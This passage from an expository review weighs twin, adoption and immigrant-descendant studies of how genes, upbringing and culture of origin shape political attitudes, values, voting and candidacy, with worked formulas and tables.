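*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) compares twins followed through childhood and adolescence with adult twins. Between ages 9 and 17, the shared environment, including the parents' influence, became much more important for political attitudes, while genes had no detectable effect. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among twins who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adulthood.

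One explanation, given in *Great minds think different*, is that heritability grows at this age because young adults can finally seek out places and people that suit their dispositions. A conservative-leaning teenager in a liberal family hears liberal opinions at dinner every night. At 23 she can choose her own friends, job and church, and identical twins will tend to make similar choices.

Heritability is a share of the total variation, so it can also rise without genes having any greater effect. If genetic differences contribute 30 units of variation, the home 40 and everything else 30, heritability is 30 per cent. If the home's 40 units disappeared, heritability would rise to 30/60, or 50 per cent. This can't fully explain the rise for political attitudes, where the genetic share started at zero, but it may partly explain the rise for religious values. Uzefovsky and colleagues report a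 study that followed the same people from adolescence to young adulthood. The heritability of religious values rose from 29 to 41 per cent while the shared environment's share fell from 44 to 37 per cent, so the home still mattered almost as much as genes in early adulthood.

The role of leaving home is less certain than the change with age, because the twins who had left by their early twenties may already have been more independent. The adults were also born earlier than the adolescents, so the comparison could mix the effects of age and generation.

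The German children's values were heritable at nine, while Americans' political attitudes were not heritable at seventeen. Political attitudes may become heritable as people learn enough about politics to connect it with what they already care about. A nine-year-old knows what it is like to want to win, to be in charge or to look after someone, but she has no experience of property taxes and can only repeat what adults have said about them. This explanation fits the data, though none of these studies followed both values and political attitudes in the same children.

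### Do identical twins grow up in more similar surroundings?

The most common objection to twin studies concerns the equal environments assumption. Identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to share a bedroom and friends, and if this makes their values more alike, the formulas will count an effect of upbringing as genetic. Defenders answer that the assumption requires only that the extra similarity in surroundings has no effect on the trait being studied, and it is hard to see how sharing a bedroom would give two people the same opinion of foreign aid.

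Researchers can test whether similar treatment makes identical twins alike by studying families where the parents are mistaken about whether their twins are identical. If treatment makes the twins similar, the parents' belief should predict how alike they turn out, but a blood test has consistently predicted this better. These studies mostly concerned traits other than politics. For political attitudes, Hatemi and colleagues compared fraternal twins with other siblings, who share just as many genes but don't grow up as twins. If being treated as twins makes people agree, fraternal twins should agree more than other siblings do.

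Fraternal twins were sometimes more alike than other siblings. Attitudes to the death penalty correlated at .41 between fraternal twin brothers and .28 between other brothers, though attitudes to abortion correlated at .42 in both groups. On the overall index of ideology, the extra effect of growing up as twins was only .01 in men and .05 in women. It was larger for party, at .08 and .16. But comparing fraternal twins with other siblings can't reveal the effect of treatment that only identical twins receive, such as being constantly mistaken for each other. Hatemi and colleagues consider such an effect very unlikely because fraternal twins also share parents, schools and a home, but this doesn't address the experiences that fraternal twins don't share.

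A better reply is that identical twins were no more similar in their political attitudes than fraternal twins throughout adolescence, when they lived together and parents could treat identical pairs alike. The difference emerged only after they had moved out. If parents' treatment caused it, that treatment must have had no effect for years and then begun to matter in adulthood. Critics could still argue that identical twins keep in closer touch as adults and go on influencing each other. However, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used new data to test purely environmental explanations for twins' similar ideologies and found little support for them. The results from the separated twins in Minnesota also make it hard to believe that shared treatment accounts for most of the resemblance.

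### Similar couples, combined genes and inconsistent answers

Other assumptions can bias the results in the opposite direction. The simple formulas assume that parents paired up at random, but people tend to marry those with similar politics. Among several thousand American couples, the correlation between spouses was .65 for ideology, compared with .23 for height and almost zero for extraversion. Hatemi and colleagues found that the similarity in ideology was not mainly because couples grew more alike over time or because people marry within their own church or income group.

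If two conservatives marry because they are conservative, they probably share some of the genes that incline people that way, and their fraternal twins will inherit more of these genes in common than the usual half. Take a true heritability of .40, with no influence from the home, and a correlation of .65 between spouses. The parents' genetic correlation is then about .65 × .40 = .26, and the expected correlations for twins are:

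rMZ = .40  and  rDZ = ½ × .40 × (1 + .26) = .25

The formulas would give a heritability of 2(.40 − .25) = .30 and a shared environment of .10, so a quarter of the genetic effect would look like an effect of the home. This matters much less for basic values, because the German parents' correlations for single values ranged only from .03 to .28.

Also, some gene variants have an effect only when another variant is present. Identical twins share all such combinations and fraternal twins share few, so these non-additive effects make the gap between the two kinds of twin wider than the formulas allow. In the Australian study, identical twins correlated at .44 for conformity and fraternal twins at .00. That would make heritability .88 and the shared environment −.44, which is impossible. The Canadian prosocial scale, with correlations of .68 and .06, would have a heritability of 124 per cent. Either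 non-additive effects or chance in small samples could produce results like these.

If they are real, they can hide an influence of the home. Imagine a value for which ordinary genetic effects account for .20 of the differences, combinations of variants at the same place in the DNA for another .20, and the home for .10. Fraternal twins share half of the ordinary effects and a quarter of those combinations:

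rMZ = .20 + .20 + .10 = .50

rDZ = .10 + .05 + .10 = .25

The formula for the shared environment gives 2(.25) − .50 = 0, although the home's true share is .10. A finding of no shared environment for a basic value therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the home. Adding data from parents only partly solves the problem, because Kandler and colleagues could estimate either non-additive effects or the surroundings that only siblings share, but not both at once. They found signs of non-additive effects for benevolence and achievement.

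This problem affects political attitudes less. In the American families, fraternal twins, other siblings, and parent-child pairs were all roughly half as similar as identical twins, as expected if genetic effects simply add together.

Measurement error mostly inflates estimates of the non-shared environment's influence. About two years after the first survey, nearly 4,000 of the American twins over 50 answered the 28 items again, and Hatemi and colleagues used the repeat answers to estimate how much of the variation was inconsistency. Inconsistency made up more than a third of the variation in the overall index, and once they had removed it, the non-shared environment accounted for only about .01. Much of what is attributed to individual experience in twin studies of politics may therefore be noise. But someone who changes her mind between surveys also looks inconsistent, so the correction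 probably also removes some real effects of experience. People were most consistent on school prayer and abortion, and much less consistent on topics like property taxes.

Studies that include parents also have to assume that genes and environments matter equally in each generation. PsyPost notes this as a limitation of the newer research on authoritarianism, because cultural norms shift. It is a particular problem for the German study of values, which compared nine-year-olds with adults of about forty. If the children grow more like their parents later, the study underestimated what parents pass on, whether through genes or teaching.

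### Comparing siblings' DNA

Researchers can avoid the dispute about how people treat twins by measuring genetic similarity directly. By chance, some pairs of ordinary siblings share a little more than half of their variable DNA and others a little less. If a trait is heritable, the pairs who share more should be more alike. Families can't see this difference, so it is unlikely to affect how they treat the siblings. Peter Visscher and colleagues used this method in 2006, without any identical twins, and obtained a heritability for height very close to the one from twin studies, as Hatemi and colleagues report. This supports the logic of twin studies in general, but it doesn't confirm the estimates for conservatism or devoutness, which researchers measure from people's answers, much less accurately than they measure height.

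Geneticists have also searched the genome for variants that are more common among conservatives or liberals. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites one such study, which pooled several groups of participants. These searches can be misleading when they compare people from different families. A variant may be common in a region where most people are also religious, and it will then predict religiousness without affecting it. Comparing siblings removes this problem, because they have the same ancestry and chance determines which of a parent's two variants each child inherits.

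## Adopted adults and the parents who raised them

Twin studies estimate the effect of the home indirectly, from the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Adoption studies estimate it more directly, because adopted children do not inherit their adoptive parents' genes. Any resemblance between them must come from life in that home or from things that go with it, such as the neighbourhood, the school and the church. Some of the resemblance may arise because children change their parents' minds.

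Families who raise their own children supply the comparison. Let c be the correlation that upbringing by a parent would produce on its own. If parents pair up at random and genetic effects simply add together, then

r(adoptive) = c  and  r(biological) = A/2 + c

Twice the difference between the two is the heritability:

A = 2(r(biological) − r(adoptive))

Suppose mothers' religiousness correlates .15 with that of their adopted children and .35 with that of their biological children (both numbers are invented). Heritability is then 2(.35 − .15) = .40, and the effect of being raised by the mother is .15.

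This c is narrower than the shared environment, C, because it leaves out anything that makes adopted siblings alike without making them like their parents, such as strictness that drives both to rebel. The direct estimate of C is the correlation between two unrelated children raised in the same home. The two numbers are also on different scales. A correlation of .15 between adoptive siblings means that the home accounts for 15 per cent of the differences among the children, while the same correlation with one parent means that this parent's score accounts for .15², or about 2 per cent.

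These formulas also assume that agencies paid no attention to the birth parents when they chose a home. Often they did, a practice called selective placement. Say that a child's religiousness depends on the birth mother's with a weight of .20 and on the adoptive mother's with a weight of .15. A church agency gives the babies of religious women to religious couples, so that the two mothers' religiousness correlates at .30. The correlation between adoptive mother and child becomes

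.15 + (.30 × .20) = .21

The extra .06 is genetic but looks like an effect of upbringing, so the heritability estimate falls from .40 to 2(.35 − .21) = .28. Selective placement therefore tends to make adoptive parents look more influential than they are.

### Political attitudes after thirty

Teenagers hear their parents' opinions every day, so resembling their parents at sixteen is weak evidence of lasting influence. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. A long-running Minnesota project had recruited the families when the children were teenagers. The adoptees had joined their families before the age of two, and at under five months on average. Many came from abroad with little information about their birth parents, which would have made it difficult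 to match them with similar adoptive parents.

The researchers used seven measures of political and religious attitudes. For most of them, both genes and upbringing contributed to the resemblance between parents and children, and mothers and fathers each contributed in both ways. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of the parental environment were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. These are comparisons among the seven measures, so upbringing didn't necessarily have a large effect on political orientation, or a larger one than genes.

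The result for religiousness agrees with the separated twins, whose devoutness was substantially heritable. The result for political orientation looks harder to square with the American twin families, in which the home accounted for much less of the differences in ideology than genes did. Part of the explanation may be the difference in scale between a correlation and a share of the variance. Imagine that each adoptive parent's ideology affects the child's with a weight of .12, and that the parents' own ideologies correlate at .65, as they did among American couples. The child's correlation with either parent is

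.12 + (.65 × .12) = .20

which a researcher would notice. But the share of the differences among children that the two parents account for together is

.12² + .12² + 2(.65 × .12 × .12) = .05

So parents can noticeably influence their children's politics even though most of the variation comes from other sources. Political orientation may also be partly a label that people tend to take from their families.

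Egalitarianism is less of a label, and wanting a more equal society is close to what Schwartz means by universalism. The egalitarianism result therefore comes closest in this study to showing that upbringing has a lasting effect on a basic value. The German twin families, by contrast, showed almost no parental influence on values beyond genes. The difference could be because the German children were at most eleven, or because an attitude to inequality is more specific than a general concern for other people.

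Willoughby and colleagues also found that genes and upbringing overlap, as they did for ideology among American women. Both influence children in the same direction, so the children of devout parents differ more from the children of indifferent parents than either influence alone would make them. Adoption separates the two influences, since a child born to devout parents can grow up in an indifferent home.

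The Minnesota families later answered four questions about political engagement. The researchers had no data on the birth parents, so they could not directly measure the genetic part of the resemblance between parents and children. *Online Appendix for "The Role of Pre- and Post-Birth Factors"* describes the standard solution, which is to estimate the total resemblance in biological families, estimate the effect of upbringing in adoptive families, and infer the genetic part from the difference. One question asked how far people agreed that every citizen has a responsibility to stay informed and vote. Agreement with that statement is closer to a value than any record of political behavior. Adoptive parents' answers did not significantly predict those of their adopted children, who were in their thirties on average. Parents and their biological children resembled each other significantly more.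 However, there were so few families that the estimates were imprecise and could have missed a moderate effect of upbringing.

In Sweden, the adoptive home's influence on whether people vote is strongest at 18, while the birth parents' is strongest at 50. In the twin studies of political attitudes, the home's influence also shrank once people had moved out. Together with the findings on adults in Minnesota, this suggests that the home's influence usually weakens with age but doesn't disappear.

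### Two sets of parents in the Swedish registers

Sweden's population registers identify the adoptive parents of people adopted within the country and, in most cases, at least one birth parent. Researchers can therefore measure the influence of both kinds of parent directly. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, linked these records to lists of everyone who stood in ten elections between 1982 and 2014. They studied 10,141 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980 and almost two million other people born in the same years. The outcome, y, is 1 if a person stood at least once for a municipal council, a county council or parliament, and 0 otherwise.

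For people whose own parents raised them, the regression is

y = β₀ + β₁P + error

where P is 1 if a parent stood for office. With no other variables included, β₁ is the difference between the proportion of candidates' children who stood and the proportion of other people's children who did. For adoptees, the equation has two sets of parents:

y = α₀ + α₁B + α₂R + error

B is 1 if a birth parent stood, and R is 1 if an adoptive parent, who did the rearing, stood. The coefficient α₁ measures the effect of whatever the child brought from the birth parents, which means genes and, in the mother's case, the pregnancy. The coefficient α₂ measures the effect of life after the adoption. A child who was never adopted has the same parents in both roles, so B and R are equal and the second equation turns into the first, with

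β₁ = α₁ + α₂

This gives the researchers a check that most adoption studies lack. If adoptive families worked quite differently from other families, the two coefficients would probably not add up to β₁.

The table shows how many percentage points a parent's candidacy added to the child's chance of standing, after adjusting for sex, year of birth, place and the number of council seats per voter. Brackets show 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

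| Who stood for office | Parents of non-adopted children | Birth parents of adoptees | Adoptive parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.0 to 6.0) | 3.4 (1.6 to 5.2) |
| Father | 5.3 | 5.7 (1.2 to 10.2) | 3.0 (0.5 to 5.5) |
| Mother | 6.3 | 1.4 (−1.5 to 4.3) | 5.9 (2.6 to 9.2) |

Only 2.27 per cent of the non-adopted children ever stood for office, so an extra 5.4 percentage points is a large effect. Among adoptees, the coefficients for birth and adoptive parents add up to 6.9, slightly more than 5.4, but the difference could easily be chance. Genes and upbringing look equally important, though the intervals are wide enough that either could matter twice as much as the other. The estimate for birth parents is especially uncertain because only 153 birth fathers and 220 birth mothers were candidates.

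Suppose an adoptee has no candidates among his birth or adoptive parents and a 3 per cent chance of standing. The coefficients for either parent imply that his chance would be about 6.5 per cent if only his birth mother had been a candidate, and 6.4 per cent if only his adoptive mother had been one. With a candidate on each side, it would be 9.9 per cent, so about nine in ten people like him would still never stand.

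If pregnancy mattered much, birth mothers should have a stronger influence than birth fathers, since both pass on genes but only mothers carry the child. The estimated influence is instead larger for birth fathers. This favours genes over pregnancy as the explanation, but only weakly, because the difference is not statistically significant. The registers also lack many birth fathers, so the two estimates come from partly different groups of adoptees.

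Politically active people often marry each other, which can distort estimates of one parent's influence. The correlation between spouses for having stood for office at least once was .50 among the parents of non-adopted children and .53 among adoptive parents, but only .18 among adoptees' birth parents. If a regression includes only the adoptive mother, her estimated effect will therefore include some of her husband's influence. When Oskarsson and colleagues included all four parents at once, the adoptive mother's effect was 3.4 points and no longer significant, and the adoptive father's was 2.8. The birth father's effect fell proportionally much less, to 4.9 points.

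### Could placement or contact explain the result?

At various times, Swedish social workers followed guidelines on matching children to adoptive parents with similar characteristics, and Oskarsson and colleagues think some selective placement probably continued. Including both sets of parents in one regression deals with part of this problem. If agencies had placed candidates' babies with candidates, the regression would still separate the two influences, because it compares children whose birth parents are alike in whether they ran for office. It can't correct for matching on other traits, such as an interest in public affairs that never led to a candidacy. However, adding a long list of the parents' recorded characteristics hardly changed the estimates. Neither did leaving out adoptees whose two sets of parents lived in the same county, where social workers and families were more likely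 to know something about each other.

Contact with birth parents would bias the result in the opposite direction, since an adoptee who learned that her birth father was a councillor might be inspired to follow him into politics. The choice of birth years reduces this risk. Until 1959, Swedish adoptees kept some legal ties to their birth parents, including a right to inherit from them. The law then cut those ties completely, and only a small fraction of adult adoptees later requested information about their birth families from official records.

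Most of the children moved to their new homes between three and twelve months of age, so the regression could be counting effects of their first months as part of the birth parents' influence. A bad start in a hospital or an infants' home might well affect a child's health or education, but it is hard to see how it would make the children of candidates in particular more likely to stand for office.

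Voting is a better test of ordinary people than standing for office, because most Swedes do it. Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, used the same kind of regression and found that adoptees were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The two influences were about equal in size. But they did not simply add together. The adoptive home made more difference to adoptees whose birth mothers did not vote. The equation therefore needs another term:

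y = α₀ + α₁B + α₂R + α₃(B × R) + error

Here B is the birth mother's voting and R is the adoptive parents'. A negative α₃ means that growing up with voters raises the chance of voting by α₂ for a child born to a non-voter, but by only α₂ + α₃ for a child born to a voter. The simplest explanation is a ceiling effect, since someone who would vote in nine elections out of ten even if non-voters raised her can't vote much more often. So upbringing can greatly affect whether one adoptee votes and barely affect whether another does.

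### What a vote or a candidacy reveals about values

Unlike questionnaires, registers include everyone who meets the criteria, not just people willing to travel to a laboratory, and they record what people did rather than how they described themselves. But the same act can reflect quite different values. One person might run for municipal council to gain power, another to keep the village school open, and a third because a friend in the local party needed more candidates.

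How easily people can become candidates also depends on where they live. Over 80 per cent of the candidacies were for municipal councils, and some Swedish municipalities have far more seats per voter than others. Oskarsson and colleagues compared a municipality with one seat for every 1,573 voters to one with a seat for every 209. Living in the second raised a person's chance of standing by 2.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as having a parent who stood. Moving to a small municipality could therefore turn someone into a candidate without changing her values.

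The researchers tested two obvious explanations for the genetic part, using men's military conscription records. These included an intelligence test and a psychologist's rating of fitness for service, which reflected traits such as independence, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. More intelligent men were more likely to stand for office, but the birth parents' influence was about as strong after allowing for both scores. People must also inherit something else that inclines them towards politics. It might be a value, such as the wish for power or a concern for other people's welfare, or just a liking for meetings and argument, and we can't tell which from a list of candidates.

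The influence of the adoptive home raises the same difficulty. It did not work through education, which rules out the explanation that political parents send their children to university and graduates then go into politics. It was strong between adoptive mothers and daughters, which Oskarsson and colleagues attribute to role modelling. A girl who sees her mother on the council learns that women can do the job, which could change what she thinks is possible for her without changing her values. Parents could also introduce their children to party colleagues. A famous surname is a less likely explanation, because the results held when the researchers considered only parents who had stood for office and lost.

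Studies of candidacy and voting therefore provide strong evidence that other parents would have changed a person's chance of taking certain actions. They are weaker evidence that the person's values would have been different than the Minnesota questionnaires, whose measure of egalitarianism concerned something people favour in itself.

### How alike are adoptive homes?

Adoption studies could miss effects of upbringing because adoptive homes cover a narrow range and seldom include the poorest. According to *Implications of the restricted range of family environments*, measurements in two adoption studies suggested that adoptive homes varied about 67 per cent less than homes in general, roughly as if every adoptee had grown up in the better half of homes.

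The narrower range of adoptive homes could hide much of the home's influence. Suppose that in the whole population, differences between homes account for 30 of every 100 units of variation, or 30 per cent. Among adoptees, those 30 units shrink by 67 per cent to about 10. With the other 70 units unchanged, the total is 80, and the home's share appears to be only 12.5 per cent.

The objection would also explain why two kinds of adoption study point to opposite conclusions about how the home affects intelligence and antisocial behaviour. Comparing the average adoptee with people who were not adopted can detect the effect of moving from a bad home to a good one, whereas correlating the members of adoptive families detects only the effects of differences among good homes.

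The Minnesota project measured the range directly, in 409 adoptive and 208 other families. Socioeconomic status varied 18 per cent less in the adoptive families, and parents' problems such as drinking, drug use and antisocial behaviour varied 41 per cent less, both well below 67 per cent. If the home's true share were 20 per cent, an 18 per cent reduction in range would make it look like 17 per cent, a 41 per cent reduction like 13 per cent, and a 67 per cent reduction like 8 per cent. The first error hardly matters, but the last would make a moderate influence look minor.

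Adoption studies can also detect effects of the home when they exist. *Are there shared environmental influences on adolescent behavior* (2009) reports significant effects on six of eight measures in same-sex siblings, accounting for 14 to 22 per cent of the differences. The measures included no values, but ranged from school achievement and IQ to substance abuse and choice of friends. These effects should not have appeared if adoptive homes were too alike to produce differences in anything.

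For studies of values, the most important differences among adoptive parents are in the values and habits they might pass on. Couples with similar incomes can still include both priests and atheists. In the Swedish research on standing for office, 6.8 per cent of adoptive fathers had been candidates, compared with 5.1 per cent of other fathers. Since candidates are a small minority in both groups, the higher figure means that adoptive fathers varied more in this respect. Their schooling also varied at least as much, with a standard deviation of 3.2 years compared with 3.0.

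The objection has less force against a regression coefficient. A correlation shrinks when the parents in a sample vary little. A coefficient such as α₂ measures the difference that a candidate in the home makes, so a shortage of candidates makes the estimate less precise but doesn't pull it towards zero. The check on the Swedish coefficients also counts against the objection. If adoptive parents had less influence than other parents, perhaps because some adoptees feel less close to them, α₁ and α₂ should add up to less than β₁. Their sum was slightly more than β₁, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest shortfall.

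These replies don't cover homes that an adoption agency would reject. For those, the best comparison is between adoptees and the biological siblings who stayed behind. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* reports this comparison for Sweden. People adopted into better homes had fewer criminal convictions, more education and higher intelligence than their siblings, and their children tended to do better than the siblings' children. The siblings may have differed before the adoption, since parents might keep an easy child and give up a difficult one, or the reverse. Losing a child could also have harmed the parents and, through them, the children who stayed. If the comparison is sound, growing up in a much worse home would have reduced the adoptees' education and raised their chance of a criminal record. It could also have changed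 their values by more than the differences among adoptive homes suggest.

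## Children of immigrants who grew up in the same country

Most adoption studies compare homes within one country, where adoptive parents usually share a national background. The epidemiological approach covers a wider range of backgrounds by comparing people who were born in the same country but whose parents came from many others.

Researchers look up how strongly people in each parental country hold some value, and test whether that average, P, predicts the value v among the children:

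v = a + bP + (age, education, income and so on) + error

b would be 1 if the children kept the whole difference between their parents' countries, and 0 if they kept none of it. Suppose support for some policy averages 4 in one country and 3 in another, and b is .25. Children of emigrants from the two countries, all born in Germany, would then differ by a quarter of a point on average. Finding that 25 groups differ in the order their countries of origin would predict is more informative than simply comparing Greek Americans with Swedish Americans, because a gap between two groups could have many causes.

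### Work and family size

Fernández and Fogli (2005), in *Culture*, applied this method to the 1970 US census, the last one that asked people where their parents were born. They selected 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 who were born in the United States to fathers from 25 countries. For each father's country, they used the share of women in the labour force in 1950, which ranged from 7% in Lebanon to over 50% in Turkey, and the fertility rate that year, which ranged from 2.1 children per woman in Austria to 6.9 in Turkey and Mexico. Lebanese wages in 1950 could hardly affect whether a Lebanese immigrant's daughter in Ohio took a job in 1970, but Lebanese beliefs about what wives should do might affect her decision if her parents had taught them to her.

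Women's labour force participation in the father's country predicted how much the daughters worked, and its fertility rate predicted how many children they had, after adjustment for their city, age and education and for their husbands' age, education and income. Women whose fathers came from a country with participation 11 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) worked 0.82 more hours a week on average, against an overall average of 10.2. Those whose fathers came from a country with a fertility rate 1.8 children higher (also one standard deviation) had 0.40 more children on average, against an overall average of 3.1. The daughters had therefore kept about a fifth of the difference in family size between their fathers' countries (.40/1.8 = .22). These figures come from a draft, but Fogli and Fernandez (2009) reached the same conclusion in the published version.

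These effects are compatible with the small role that twin studies usually find for the home. Hours of work varied widely among the women, with a standard deviation of 16.3, so 0.82 hours is only .05 of a standard deviation. Squaring that figure shows that the father's country accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in hours between individual women. For number of children, the share is about 5 per cent. Country of origin can explain much of the difference between group averages while barely helping to predict what one woman will do.

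Even the group averages follow the countries of origin only loosely. With every country weighted equally, the correlation between the daughters' average and the home-country figure is .25 for hours of work and .13 for children. The regression gives clearer results, perhaps because it adjusts for education and income and gives more weight to large groups. But leaving out Italy or Mexico changed the regression results little.

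Differences in skill could also explain these results. Parents from countries where many women worked may have been better educated, and their daughters may have found jobs more easily. Fernández and Fogli's best evidence against this is that the 1950 figure for women's work did not predict how much the sons of immigrants worked, which it should have done if it reflected a group's general job prospects. The fertility figure did predict how many children the sons had, as it should if families pass on a preference for many or few. The result for work is not completely secure, because the father's country no longer had a significant effect when the researchers counted weeks of work instead of hours and adjusted for the average education of each ethnic group in the women's own generation.

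Hours of work and number of children measure behaviour, which can reflect other people's values as well as one's own. The country a husband's parents came from also predicted how much his wife worked, apparently better than her own parents' country did. Some of these women may have stayed at home because their husbands wanted them to.

### Trust and redistribution

Surveys measure what people think more directly. In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) studied whether people said that "most people can be trusted" or that one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Trust is strictly a belief about others rather than a value, but people who trust others will find it easier to live by values such as benevolence. Algan and Cahuc used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and compared descendants of immigrants from 24 countries or regions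 with people living in those places around 2000.

They also divided the Americans by when their families had probably arrived. Among those whose families arrived later, the level of trust in the country of origin predicted their own level of trust, with an R² of .19 across the 24 origins (a correlation of about .44). Among those whose families arrived earlier, R² was .00. When the researchers assigned each person a country of origin at random, the relationship disappeared, so the first result is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

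Algan and Cahuc conclude that families pass on the level of trust their country had when they left. Among descendants of earlier emigrants, Americans of French descent were 4 percentage points more likely to trust others than those of Swedish descent, but among descendants of later emigrants they were less likely to. The Sweden that people left in the 1880s was poor, with more than 1 per cent of the population emigrating each year, and in the early 1900s it set a world record for days lost in labour disputes. If Algan and Cahuc are right, a person's trust depends on when their ancestors emigrated as well as on where they came from.

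The evidence for the earlier period is weak, though. A critical comment also called *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2012) points out that most estimates for that period come from tiny samples, and that the 2000 World Values Survey, which supplied the figures for the countries of origin, contains many anomalies. The division by arrival is also rough, because families that left Europe only a few years apart may fall into different groups. A second-generation American born in 1909, whose parents had arrived by then, belongs to the earlier group, while the later group includes a fourth-generation American born in 1962, whose immigrant ancestor arrived by about 1912 if a generation is 25 years.

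In a blog post, an economist (Econlib, 2017) interprets Algan and Cahuc's results as showing that about 45 per cent of the difference in trust persists. The economist also objects that they adjusted for education and income. Immigrants' children may come to trust others partly because they do well at school and at work, so the adjustment removes some of the assimilation the study was meant to measure.

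Luttmer and Singhal (2011) used data from many countries of residence as well as many countries of origin. The European Social Survey asked people in 32 countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the government should reduce differences in income. Among 6,249 migrants, each extra point in the birth country's average answer was associated with an answer .34 points higher. Among 4,632 people who were born where they lived but had at least one parent from another of the 32 countries, the corresponding figure for the parent's birth country was .23, with a 95 per cent interval of about .06 to .40.

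The national averages spanned about 1.6 points. Two people born in the same country, with parents from opposite ends of that range, would differ by about .37 of a point (.23 × 1.6). More than three quarters of the gap between their parents' countries would have disappeared in one generation. Selection and errors in measuring the averages could make this loss look larger than it was.

Most people in the second-generation sample had one immigrant and one native parent. When both parents came from the same foreign country, the estimate doubled to about .34, but it was too imprecise for the increase to be statistically significant. Even if the increase is real, it could be because parents have more influence when they agree, or because people who care about keeping their culture are more likely to marry someone who shares it.

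Support for redistribution is an attitude rather than a value. It could come from universalism, from expecting to gain personally, or from believing that the poor are unlucky rather than lazy. Luttmer and Singhal adjusted for income, education and employment, which makes self-interest a less likely explanation, but they could not separate a concern for equality from a belief about what causes poverty. The attitude did carry over into behaviour, as migrants from countries that favour redistribution were more likely to vote for parties that favour it.

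In 2025 Richwine applied the same approach to the United States in a study in the *Atlantic Economic Journal*. *CIS Scholar's Study of Cultural Persistence Published in Atlantic Economic Journal* (Richwine, 2025) presents it as further evidence that traits immigrants bring with them often persist into the second generation and beyond. Richwine works for the Center for Immigration Studies (CIS), which campaigns for less immigration.

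### Some attitudes fade faster than others

A difference that lasts one generation may still disappear within three. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, traced 24 attitudes across four generations of Americans of British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican descent, using General Social Survey data from 1978 to 2014.

The researchers could not follow actual families, so they approximated them by grouping people by generation and birth year. The first generation consists of immigrants born between 1892 and 1916, the second of immigrants' children born between 1917 and 1941, and so on to a fourth generation born from 1967. Because the first group was so small, the researchers assumed that immigrants born between 1917 and 1941 had the same attitudes. This method avoids comparing the great-grandchildren of Italians who arrived in 1910 with Italians who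 arrived in 1990 from a very different Italy.

For each attitude, Giavazzi and colleagues measured how far a group was from the American norm, which they defined as the average among fourth-generation Americans of European descent. They counted a group as converging if its distance from the norm had at least halved since the first generation. The table gives the percentage of cases that converged.

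| Attitudes about | By the second generation | By the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful) | 33 | 81 |
| Family and children | 43 | 67 |
| Gender roles | 43 | 64 |
| Abortion | little different from the fourth | 57 |
| Whether work or luck brings success | little different from the fourth | 57 |
| Sexual behaviour | little different from the fourth | 43 |
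| Politics and the role of government | little different from the fourth | 43 |

Trust changed especially late. By the second generation, only one of the seven groups had halved its distance from the norm, but by the fourth, five had. The other two, Americans of Italian and Mexican descent, remained less trusting. Studies that stop at immigrants' children, as most do, would therefore make trust look far more persistent than it is.

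The lower rows are much less reliable. There are only seven groups, so one group changes the figure for an attitude by 14 percentage points, the whole difference between 43 and 57. The change between the second and fourth generations was statistically significant only for cooperation and family. In an earlier version of the paper, Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov listed redistribution, children's independence and premarital sex among the attitudes that converge quickly, but all three are among the slower ones in the final version.

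Giavazzi and colleagues explain the different speeds with a model in which the child of immigrants compares costs and benefits. She adopts the majority's view if

(1 − q)θ₁V − qθ₂V > dτ + z

q is the chance that the next person she deals with belongs to her own minority, and V is what the two can gain by dealing with each other. She loses a fraction θ₁ of that gain with members of the majority if she keeps her parents' view, and a fraction θ₂ with members of the minority if she gives it up. On the right, τ is the effort her parents put into teaching her their view, d is how well their teaching works, and z is her reluctance to change.

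Let V be 10, θ₁ be .3 and θ₂ be .2. If one in ten of the people she deals with comes from her own group, the benefit of changing is .9 × 3 − .1 × 2 = 2.5. In a neighbourhood where half do, the benefit is only .5 × 3 − .5 × 2 = .5. If the benefit must exceed 1.5 for her to change, she changes in the first case but not in the second. Distrust is a serious disadvantage for anyone who has to work and trade with strangers, so θ₁ is large for trust. An unusual opinion about premarital sex does little harm at work, but parents may care about it a great deal.

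The model also suggests that groups with strong family ties or segregated neighbourhoods should converge more slowly. Across the seven groups, the share of attitudes that converged correlated at −.62 with the strength of family ties and −.56 with segregation. Both correlations have the expected sign, but neither is statistically significant, because with only seven groups a correlation has to reach about .75 in absolute value.

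In *From Origin to Destination*, a thesis on immigrant families in Europe, Ng (2023) found that attitudes to gender roles adapt more to the country of residence than ideas about the best family size do. Ng suggests that this is because gender roles are central to public debates about integration, while people regard family size as private. In France, the children of immigrants had children at much the same rate as the majority, but their ideal family size still reflected the norms of their parents' country.

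In the United States in 1970, by contrast, origin did predict how many children women had. The countries and periods differ in too many ways to identify the reason. As with votes and candidacies, behaviour can be a poor guide to values. A couple may want four children but have two because of rents and working hours.

### Emigrants' descendants and the people who stayed

Immigrants' descendants can become more like their neighbours without becoming less like people in the country their family left, because both countries may be changing in the same direction. Giavazzi and colleagues measured similarity to the country of origin by comparing Americans with people of the same age group in the countries their families came from. For trust, the coefficient linking the two groups was .39 among immigrants, .34 among their children, .26 in the third generation and .22 in the fourth. The link weakened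 but was still statistically significant after about a century.

They also compared the Americans with the first emigrants' generation in the old country. For most of the nine attitudes with similar questions in both surveys, the association again weakened from one generation to the next. But these comparisons use national averages, and emigrants often came from particular regions and social classes. A comparison with relatives or neighbours who stayed behind would show more clearly what leaving had changed.

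### Inherited culture or blocked adaptation?

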